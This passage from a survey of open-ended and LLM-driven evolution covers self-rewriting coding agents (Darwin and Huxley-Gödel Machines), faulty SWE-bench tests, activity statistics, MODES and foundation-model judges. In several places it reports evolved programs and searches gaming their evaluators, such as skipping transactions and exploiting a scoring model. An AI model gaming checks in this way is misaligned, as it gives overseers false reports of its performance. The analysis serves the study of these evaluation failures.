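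Ishibashi and colleagues also write that inspection improved the larger model's results, but the table shows one tie and one small loss. With the smaller model, the inspector found nothing and used tokens that could have gone toward generating more programs. The larger model's strong results without inspection are more surprising, because false scores should strongly distort the choice of parents. The figures are the better of two runs, so the exploits may have appeared late or spoiled only one run. A coding agent might also rewrite a parent that exploits the scoring as a legitimate program. Ishibashi and colleagues did not distinguish between these possibilities.

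Where a precise check is possible, it may be enough to prevent exploits. Oved and colleagues used an evaluator for circle packing that validated each packing itself, and they found no exploits among the best programs of 120 runs. But their language model was different from Vesper's and could only propose code, while Vesper's agents could also work with the files around the code.

### Agents that rewrite their own code

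No simple check on a program's output can measure its ability to produce better descendants. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will be beneficial. Such proofs are unattainable in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces them with test results.

Their system evolves coding agents, each made up of a fixed language model and the code around it, such as its tools and working procedure. A parent agent analyses its own test logs, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The child enters the archive if it can still edit code, a minimal criterion like those in novelty search. An agent's chance of becoming a parent rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.

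Agents were scored on SWE-bench, where they fix problems in existing Python software, or on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume that better results on coding tests indicate a better ability to self-modify, because changing one's own code is also a coding task.

After 80 iterations, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved had risen from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The evolved agents could view and edit parts of a file instead of whole files, and they made several attempts at a task and used a language model to choose the best one. Some of this added structure must have been useful for coding, since the language model had not changed.

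Other tests suggest that the agents' improvements extended beyond one benchmark. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks, about twice as many as its ancestor. With a newer language model, it solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19% for the ancestor.

These results measure how well the agents code, not how well they produce better descendants. A comparison in which the original agent made all the modifications gives better evidence of the latter. Its early changes helped, but the gains soon tapered off, which suggests that the evolved agents had become better at modifying code. The best agent's line of descent also included two drops in score. A rule that accepted only improvements would have blocked that line, as it would have blocked some routes to EQU in Avida.

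*Hyperagents* (2026) points out that this design is limited by its fixed, handwritten procedure for turning test results into instructions for the next change. Recursive improvement therefore depends on coding ability and self-modification ability improving together. The paper instead makes the procedure part of the code that agents can modify.

### Scoring an agent by its descendants

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested the assumption directly and changed the selection rule. They borrowed the biological term clade, meaning an ancestor with all its descendants. What they want to know about an agent is how good the best member of its clade will eventually be. They estimate this by pooling the test results of all members so far:

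lineage score = tasks passed by the whole clade ÷ tasks attempted by the whole clade.

Suppose agents A and B each have two children, and every agent attempts 60 tasks.

| Agent | Its own result | Its children's results | Lineage score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 passed (50%) | 27 and 24 passed | 81 ÷ 180 = 45% |
| B | 24 passed (40%) | 33 and 36 passed | 93 ÷ 180 = 52% |

The Darwin Gödel Machine would be more likely to choose A as the next parent, because A has the higher score and both agents have the same number of children. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would favour B, because both of B's children scored higher than B. It still chooses partly at random, so that agents with few results are sometimes chosen.

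The pooled lineage score is an average, but the aim is to find the best descendant. Wang and colleagues reduce this mismatch by giving promising agents more tests. If B's better child attempts another 60 tasks and again passes 36, B's lineage score rises to 129 ÷ 240, or 54%, even though no agent has changed. An agent without children has a lineage score equal to its own score, so the method adds no information about a new agent.

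To compare the two kinds of score, the group recorded the highest success rate among each agent's descendants in the completed family trees, then calculated how well different scores correlated with it. For the lineage score, they left out the agent's own results and the branch containing its best descendant, because that branch includes the result the score was being tested against. SICA is another self-modifying system that selects by test results. The weighted figures give more weight to scores based on more tests.

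| Score used for prediction | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Lineage score | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

An agent's own test results therefore predicted its descendants' success only weakly. The lineage score was a better predictor in every column, but only slightly better on SWE-bench without the weighting. An agent with many descendants is also more likely to have at least one that scores high, which could affect all these correlations.

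In a direct comparison limited to 800 task attempts, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The saving in computing time was much clearer, with the Huxley-Gödel Machine using 517 processor hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine using 1,231.

The better selection rule may not be the only reason for the better results. The Huxley-Gödel Machine tests agents one task at a time and creates a new agent whenever the number of attempts so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. This allows about 55 agents after 800 attempts. If the Darwin Gödel Machine tested every agent on all 60 tasks, 800 attempts would cover only about 13 agents.

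### Faults in SWE-bench

The lineage score still consists of benchmark results. If an agent passes a test for the wrong reason, the false pass counts in favour of all its ancestors. Both groups used SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench that people had checked, and Zhang and colleagues chose it because they believed all its tasks were solvable.

Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) now rates the benchmark as flawed. OpenAI audited it in February 2026 and found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Of 138 problems that models often failed, at least 59.4% (about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

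Memorised answers alone probably don't explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's rise from 20% to 50%, because the ancestor used the same language model as its descendants. But a descendant's new tools might have helped it use what the model had memorised. Faulty tests can also favour an agent that happens to write code in the expected form over one that writes an equally correct solution in a different form.

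Wang and colleagues checked their results on other tasks. In a larger run on all 500 tasks, evolution raised the success rate from 53.2% to 61.4%. On 207 tasks from a related benchmark not used in selection, the evolved agent solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor, a smaller gain. Because of concerns about contamination, they also tested the agent on the more recent SWE-bench-Live, where it solved 27.0% of tasks, compared with 24.7% for the previous leader.

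### Evolution compared with independent samples

A high final score does not show that evolution was necessary, because an experimenter might score as well by asking the language model for thousands of unrelated programs and keeping the best. This independent sampling has a single round of selection but no inheritance, so comparing it with evolution tests whether building on earlier programs helps. Yaeger and colleagues' lockstep runs removed selection instead and kept inheritance.

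The IBM team's two papers use the same 600 evolutionary runs. The runs cover five tasks and three methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve), with 40 runs of 200 iterations for each combination of task and method. All of them use gpt-5-mini as the language model.

*Evolution or Illusion?* asks how to divide a fixed number of iterations between many short runs and a few long ones. The best division depended on the task, the method and the total budget, and the ranking of the methods also varied. On Cloudcast, EvoX was the worst of the three with one run and the best with 40. Researchers who report a single run can therefore choose the wrong method as the best. Oved and colleagues also report that AdaEvolve gained nothing after 40 iterations on transaction scheduling. But they scored every program that the official evaluator accepted, including the one that skipped 297 transactions, so the 40-iteration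 figure probably reflects how early the exploit appeared.

The second paper compares evolution with 8,000 independent samples per task. Oved and colleagues matched the two methods by tokens instead of by number of programs, the usual measure, because an evolutionary prompt includes the parent and other programs from the archive. Each evolved program used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens on average, depending on the task and method, while a sample used about 4,000 to 6,000. At 27,000 tokens per evolved program and 5,000 per sample, 40 million tokens are enough for about 1,500 evolved programs or 8,000 samples.

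The following ratios divide the best evolved score by the best sampled score, so a value above 1 means evolution did better. The researchers first removed the exploits they had found from both the evolved and the sampled programs.

| Task | Equal number of programs | Equal number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn (spreading points in a triangle) | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 |
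| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 |
| PRISM (scheduling work for language models) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With token use held equal, evolution won by 5% or less, or lost, in 12 of the 15 task-method combinations. The team calls evolution's usual advantage "often an accounting artifact". Yet counting tokens reduced the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07, so the advantage was already small on four of the five tasks. Removing exploits had a much larger effect in one case, cutting AdaEvolve's ratio on transaction scheduling from 5.06 to 1.02.

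A small percentage difference can also be important. In circle packing, the best evolved total was 2.636, so an evolved-to-sampled ratio of 1.04 puts the best sampled packing below 2.55, well short of the 2.634 that people had already achieved. AlphaEvolve's celebrated improvement on that human result was less than 0.1%.

The comparison ended when the samples ran out, after 28 to 48 million tokens, or about a fifth of what the evolutionary runs had used. By then, more samples brought little improvement on most tasks, while scores in the evolutionary runs were still rising. Oved and colleagues therefore regard their ratios as lower bounds on evolution's advantage.

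The paper attributes the exception, Heilbronn, to a long path of possible improvements, where editing a good program keeps producing better ones. On the other tasks, a fresh program was nearly as good, so selecting on the score did little to favour accumulating parts over many generations. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution again did better on Heilbronn, by 17 to 26%, but by only 1 to 7% on circle packing. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, however, evolution did better by 53 to 59% on Cloudcast, where gpt-5-mini had shown almost no difference. The value of building on earlier programs therefore depends on the language model as well as the task.

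## Activity statistics and foundation models as judges of evolved systems

Systems that evolve programs with language models score those programs on fixed tasks. An experimenter who wants open-ended evolution, which keeps producing new and more complex forms, has no such task and needs another way to judge the results. From the 1990s, researchers computed statistics from records of which genes or species survived, mostly to assess a system after it had run. More recently, they have also used foundation models, large neural networks trained on large amounts of text or images, to judge which results are interesting and steer the search accordingly.

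### Activity statistics

Norman Packard and Mark Bedau developed evolutionary activity statistics in the early 1990s. They reasoned that an innovation makes a difference if it persists and organisms keep using it. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998), Bedau, Snyder and Packard turned the statistics into a test that later researchers applied to many systems.

The experimenter first decides what to count as a component, such as a gene, a whole genotype or a species. A component's activity is the number of time steps it has existed so far, and it falls to zero if the component dies out. Here is the calculation for a toy population with four genes.

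| Gene | Steps at which it exists | Activity at step 3 | Activity at step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 to 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Q | 1 to 3 | 3 | 0 |
| R | 3 to 6 | 1 | 4 |
| S | 5 and 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Diversity (genes present) | | 3 | 3 |
| Total activity | | 7 | 12 |
| Mean activity (total ÷ diversity) | | 2.3 | 4 |

A fourth statistic, new activity, covers only components that have recently proved useful. It is the sum of the activities that fall within a narrow window, divided by diversity. If the window contains only the value 4, new activity at step 6 is 4 ÷ 3, or about 1.3, and all of it comes from R.

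A gene can also persist by luck. Bedau and colleagues therefore ran a second simulation, called a neutral shadow, beside each original. It copied the timing of births and deaths but chose at random which organisms reproduced and which died, as the lockstep runs in Polyworld later did. They used it to measure how much activity builds up without adaptation, and set the window for new activity around the activity value that was equally common in both runs.

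The long-term trends then place a system in one of three classes.

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero |
| 2: bounded adaptive activity | bounded | positive | bounded |
| 3: unbounded adaptive activity | unbounded | positive | bounded |

A statistic is unbounded if its highest value so far keeps growing at least in proportion to time. In class 3, total activity is unbounded too, because it equals diversity times mean activity.

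Bedau and colleagues applied the test to Echo, John Holland's simulated world of agents that fight, trade and mate, and to two databases of fossil families. Echo fell into class 1 or class 2 at every setting they tried, while the fossil record fell into class 3. They suspected that no existing artificial system belonged in class 3.

Bedau and colleagues tested the fossil record less strictly, though, because it has no neutral shadow. They assumed instead that any family successful enough to leave fossils had already shown its adaptive value. They also acknowledged that recent fossils are more plentiful than old ones, which exaggerates the growth in diversity. Neither half of the comparison measured complexity, so a world that kept producing new kinds of equally simple organisms would qualify for class 3.

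### Toy models that passed the test

Maley (1999), in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, tried to build the simplest model that would reach class 3. His third attempt, Urmodel 3, is a grid of 256 × 256 hosts, each with a fixed 32-bit string. Parasites, also 32 bits long, spread from host to host. A parasite's fitness is the number of its bits that match its host's, and a new parasite replaces a neighbour if it matches at least as well. One new parasite in ten has a flipped bit. Spreading to a host that has never had a parasite succeeds only a tenth of the time, so the grid fills slowly, and Maley stopped each run when it was half full.

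Over 50 runs, diversity and mean activity kept growing and new activity stayed positive, which Maley took to mean that the model had passed. But no parasite can match more than 32 bits, which tightly limits what any of them can do. Maley wrote that "no one would be satisfied" with the model as an open-ended system. He objected that he had supplied all the niches himself and that the results would never surprise anyone, and he proposed also requiring that the maximum complexity of organisms keep growing.

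Alastair Channon disputed that Urmodel 3 had passed the test. In *Passing the ALife test* (2001), he pointed out that the model had less new activity than its neutral shadow and that Maley had examined only the initial growth stage. Maley had expected the two activity curves to cross eventually, because the model's was rising and the shadow's was falling. He also defended stopping early, arguing that life on Earth has not yet filled the space available to it. A test based on long-term limits cannot settle the dispute, because the answer depends on how one extends a curve beyond the data.

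In Maley's next model, Urmodel 4, the hosts also evolve, and they do better the less their parasites match them. Hosts therefore evolve resistance to a successful parasite, which soon disappears. New activity was higher than in the shadow, but mean activity was lower, because selection removed components faster than chance would. Channon counted the low mean activity against the model. Maley took it to show that a measure of persistence can miss an arms race, and he suggested counting components that spread unusually fast. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* uses a measure somewhat closer to this, in which a species' activity depends on its population size and not only on whether it exists.

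### Geb and a stricter neutral control

Channon's own system, Geb, passed the test. In Geb, agents with evolving neural networks turn, move, fight and reproduce on a grid of 20 × 20 squares. There is no fitness function, and agents live or die only through one another's actions. Channon counted as components only the genetic rules that an agent used to build its network. In a typical run of six million time steps, total and mean activity grew far faster than in the shadow, and new activity stayed positive.

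Channon then questioned the test, mainly because the shadow evolves too. After millions of steps of random breeding, its genes differ from those of the real population, so it no longer shows what chance would do to the real one. He also objected to the mean, because a single gene that never disappears can keep raising it forever. When he used the median instead, Geb's advantage over its shadow appeared bounded.

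*Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (Channon, 2006) dealt with both problems. Every 1,000 steps, the program resets the shadow to an exact copy of the real population and then lets it breed at random. A component gains a point if it survives in the real run but not in the shadow, loses one if it survives only in the shadow, and otherwise keeps its score. Suppose that in the toy population, gene P survived in the shadow at five of its six steps, but gene R survived there at only one of its four. P then scores 1 and R scores 3, so there is stronger evidence that R, the younger gene, is useful.

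Geb typically passed the revised test, with unbounded median activity, although in 20 runs three populations effectively died out and two stagnated. Channon also cites experiments by Stout and Spector, who deliberately tried to reach class 3 with systems that nobody would consider lifelike, and failed. The revised test is therefore harder for such systems to pass than the original. But Geb limits each network to 20 neurons, so a pass cannot mean that the agents' brains can grow without limit.

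The result of an activity test can depend heavily on the neutral control. de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, studied a world in which agents evolve traits such as speed, lifespan and the ability to detect prey. They applied the first three steps of a longer procedure from Channon (2024), *A Procedure for Testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*. In 20 runs of two million steps, uncorrected total activity seemed unbounded in eight runs, bounded in four and unclear in eight. After correction with a regularly reset neutral shadow, no run passed. Total and median activity fell below zero, and new activity was almost always zero.

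De Pinho and Sinapayen treated each value of a trait, such as a speed of 3, as a separate gene, and they suggest that using whole individuals or species instead might give a different result. They also classified the curves by eye. Bedau and colleagues had already pointed out that the experimenter must choose the components before calculating anything, so the statistics would not directly register an entirely new kind of component. They expected major innovations to leave traces at other levels too, much as the origin of multicellular life would show up in a count of cell types.

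### The MODES measurements

In *The MODES Toolbox*, Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues (2019) treated open-endedness as a matter of degree rather than sorting systems into open-ended and closed ones. They proposed four measurements for comparing systems.

Before measuring anything, they remove most of the noise in two steps. They keep only genomes that still have descendants a set number of generations later, which discards most harmful mutants. They then reduce each remaining genome to its informative sites, the positions where replacing an instruction with a blank one lowers fitness. Lenski and colleagues had tested the first EQU program in Avida similarly. The four measurements are:

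- change, the number of persistent genomes that were not in the previous sample;
- novelty, the number that have never appeared in any sample;
- complexity, the largest number of informative sites in any persistent genome;
- ecology, the entropy of the mix of persistent genomes.

Take three genomes, *a*, *b* and *c*, with 12, 15 and 20 informative sites.

| Sample | Persistent genomes | Change | Novelty | Complexity | Ecology (bits) |
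|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | – | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | *b* | 1 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | *a* | 1 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 4 | *b* and *c*, equally common | 2 | 1 | 20 | 1 |

The third sample shows why the toolbox separates change from novelty. A population that alternates between two old forms as its environment changes continues to score for change but no longer scores for novelty.

Dolson and colleagues tried the measurements on systems whose behaviour they already understood. One was NK landscapes, a family of artificial fitness functions for strings of bits. With 20 bits, complexity rose to 20 and stopped, and with 100 bits it reached 100. Making similar individuals share their fitness increased change, novelty and ecology but reduced complexity. An experimenter who added the four measurements into one score would therefore have to decide how much complexity to give up for diversity.

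In an Avida world that rewarded only copying, complexity rose quickly, then declined and levelled off. In a world that also rewarded logic functions, complexity was still rising when the experiment ended. Both results match what earlier work on Avida would predict, which supports the measurement, but they are only weak evidence of how the toolbox would perform on an unfamiliar system.

The complexity measurement would be risky as a reward. Dolson and colleagues warn that a fragile genome can seem more complex than a robust one that achieves the same result. If changing any of a program's 50 instructions would break it, all 50 count as informative. Selection for a high count could therefore produce brittle programs. Researchers can also measure the framework's categories in very different ways. When Lisa Soros applied an early version of the framework to Chromaria, a world of coloured circles,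 she used a structural count for complexity, the number of elements in each creature's controlling network.

*Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) argues that some existing metrics make sense only in Avida, and that classifying a system as open-ended does not explain how it became open-ended. The second objection matters most to people trying to build such systems, because a failing novelty score does not show what to change.

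### Language models that choose tasks

A learning agent in a large simulated world has endless possible tasks. POET narrowed them down by discarding obstacle courses that were too easy or too hard. But a task can have the right difficulty and still waste training time. After an agent has learned to collect one piece of wood, it can learn to collect two, and then three, without gaining a new skill.

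*OMNI* (2023) proposes using a language model to judge which learnable tasks are interesting. Learning progress, the rate at which the agent's success on a task is changing, identifies the tasks it can currently learn. The language model then picks the ones that are worthwhile and different from those the agent has mastered. The paper presents this as an answer to Goodhart's law. Selecting tasks with a handwritten formula for interestingness can lead to tasks that score well but bore people, and a model trained on human writing has learned a much broader idea of what people find interesting.

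In the paper's experiments, agents did better when tasks were chosen using both learning progress and the language model's judgement than when they were chosen by learning progress alone or at random. The comparison with learning progress alone is more useful because it isolates the effect of that judgement.

OMNI uses a language model as a proxy for human interest when choosing tasks, but it rewards the agent for completing them. Training therefore gives the agent little incentive to exploit errors in the model's judgments, so OMNI's success does not show that the model would remain a reliable judge if agents were selected using those judgments.

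*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) removes part of this protection, because a foundation model also invents the tasks and writes the code for their environments. The system gives the model a small batch of related tasks from an archive as inspiration. After the model writes a new task, a second check compares it with the most similar ones in the archive and rejects it if it is not novel, surprising or otherwise worthwhile. The paper gives two reasons for this check: the full archive is too long for the model to consider at once, and models are often better at recognising a good solution than at producing one.

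Tasks that pass the check can inspire later tasks, so the archive has inheritance and selection, and it selects for a model's approval. A task that merely sounded original could also pass and inspire later tasks. Requiring agents to learn the tasks offers some protection, but an agent can also learn a dull task with an attractive description.

### Searching simulations with an image-text model

*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (2024) introduced ASAL, which evaluates whole simulations by their appearance. The systems it searches include Boids, a model of flocking birds, and Lenia, a cellular automaton with smoothly varying values whose patterns can look like microscopic animals. ASAL adjusts a simulation's settings, runs it and passes the resulting images to a model such as CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures.

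The model converts an image or a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers treated as an arrow of length 1. Images with similar content have arrows that point in similar directions. The dot product *u* · *v* of two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Let θ be a simulation's settings, *z_t* the embedding of its image at time *t*, and *p_t* the embedding of a text that describes the desired image. ASAL has three objectives.

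| Aim | Formula |
|---|---|
| Match a description | choose θ to maximise the average over *t* of *z_t* · *p_t* |
| Keep producing new images | choose θ to minimise the average over *t* of the largest *z_t* · *z_s* with *s* < *t* |
| Cover many outcomes | choose θ₁, …, θ_*n* to minimise the average over *i* of the largest *z*(θ_*i*) · *z*(θ_*j*) with *j* ≠ *i* |

The first formula measures similarity to a target, as in Woolley and Stanley's attempts to re-evolve images, but it compares meaning instead of pixels. The other two resemble novelty search, but they use the embedding instead of a hand-chosen description of behaviour. The second compares each image with the most similar earlier one from the same run, and the third compares the final images of different simulations.

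The paper reports that ASAL found previously unseen Lenia and Boids patterns, as well as cellular automata that the paper calls open-ended like Conway's Game of Life. That comparison needs some care because people have built elaborate machines in the Game of Life by arranging its cells deliberately, but from a random start on a finite grid it usually settles into still and blinking patterns.

### Do new images mean greater complexity?

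Lower scores are better under the second formula. To see what it rewards, suppose the embeddings have only two dimensions, so that each image corresponds to a direction on a circle. In one simulation, the direction turns by 30° with every image. In another, it alternates between 0° and 90°.

| Simulation | Score after 4 images | After 12 images | After 24 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning by 30° each time | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
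| Alternating between two directions | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

In a short run, the alternating simulation wins because its one change is large. In a longer run, its repetitions count against it, so the formula does favour continued change. But the turning simulation runs out of new directions after 12 images, when it has gone all the way round the circle. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and therefore many more directions, but only a finite number of them can be at least 30° apart. Any simulation that runs long enough must eventually produce images close to earlier ones, even if its inhabitants are still evolving.

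*Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) argues that truly open-ended behaviour will move outside any predefined measure. It therefore focuses on mechanisms that might keep producing novelty, and uses a learned description of Lenia patterns to encourage variety within a population.

The formula doesn't measure what causes the images to change, so the 12 directions could come from 12 stages of a developing ecosystem or from one blob that slowly changes colour and shape. Earlier cases show that images can fail to reflect differences in organisation or complexity. The pictures from the well-organised and disorganised skull networks would have identical embeddings, and an image model would probably have missed much of the rise in complexity that occurred in DISHTINY without a change of body form.

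Appearance provides some evidence of complexity. A very simple system may produce only a few kinds of image, so sustained visual novelty could require some complexity, as Lehman and Stanley argued for novel behaviour. Embeddings also ignore much meaningless variation. Two images of random static differ in nearly every pixel, but both look like static and should have similar embeddings. The distance between embeddings is therefore a better measure of change than the distance between pixels, but it still measures only change in appearance. Determining whether complexity has risen also requires examining the simulation itself, for instance by disabling its parts.

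*Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a successor called ASAL++, which adds a second model, Gemma-3, to generate new descriptions for Lenia to match. ASAL then searches for settings that fit each description. The process repeats with a new target each time, so the search need not stop when it reaches one. However, the experimenter now depends on one model to generate productive targets and on the other to detect when the simulation has reached them. Both respond to a simulation's appearance, so the added model does not supply the missing information about how the simulation works.

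*Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025), another search of a Lenia-like world, notes that most artificial evolutionary systems reach a plateau in complexity. Its survey of ways to evaluate these systems includes Langton's lambda, MODES, and measures based on data compressibility. Unlike image embeddings, several of these measures use information about the rules or organisms that may not be visible in an image.

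### Model judges compared with people

The clearest advantage of a model over a person as a judge is that it saves human time. A single failed attempt to re-evolve the Picbreeder skull tested 4.5 million images, and a person who spent one second on each would need 52 days without sleep. Activity statistics require computing time instead. A neutral shadow requires simulating a second population, and finding the informative sites in a genome of 100 instructions takes about 100 extra fitness tests.

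Models are also more consistent in some respects. A fixed image model gives the same picture the same embedding every time. A language model's answer may change with the wording of the question, and it can vary even for the same wording if the model samples its words partly at random. Activity statistics are exact once the components are fixed, but de Pinho and Sinapayen still had to decide by eye whether a curve was levelling off. Dolson and colleagues recommend fitting mathematical models to such curves instead.

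Consistency can be a drawback in a judge of novelty. Picbreeder's visitors had different tastes, so one could continue a lineage that another would have abandoned. A single model applies the same criteria to every candidate, so a lineage it rates too low is lost unless the archive protects it.

A fixed judge is also easier to exploit, because a search can test millions of candidates against the same weaknesses. In ASAL, the search can change only a simulation's settings and not individual pixels, which limits how it can exploit the judge. A search over programs or texts has more freedom. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in machine learning, 16 of them new first-hand accounts. In one case, an evolutionary search exploited the model that was scoring it, and a judge that compared candidates with one another was harder to exploit.

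Comparison may help because the judge sees a suspicious candidate next to a legitimate one, whereas a model scoring a candidate alone has to supply its own standard. One anecdote is not enough to establish how often comparison helps, and a candidate that misleads the judge in every comparison would still win. Picbreeder's visitors also compared images side by side instead of scoring them. They could lose interest in a trick after seeing it a few times, while a fixed model with no record of earlier candidates will reward the same trick in every generation.
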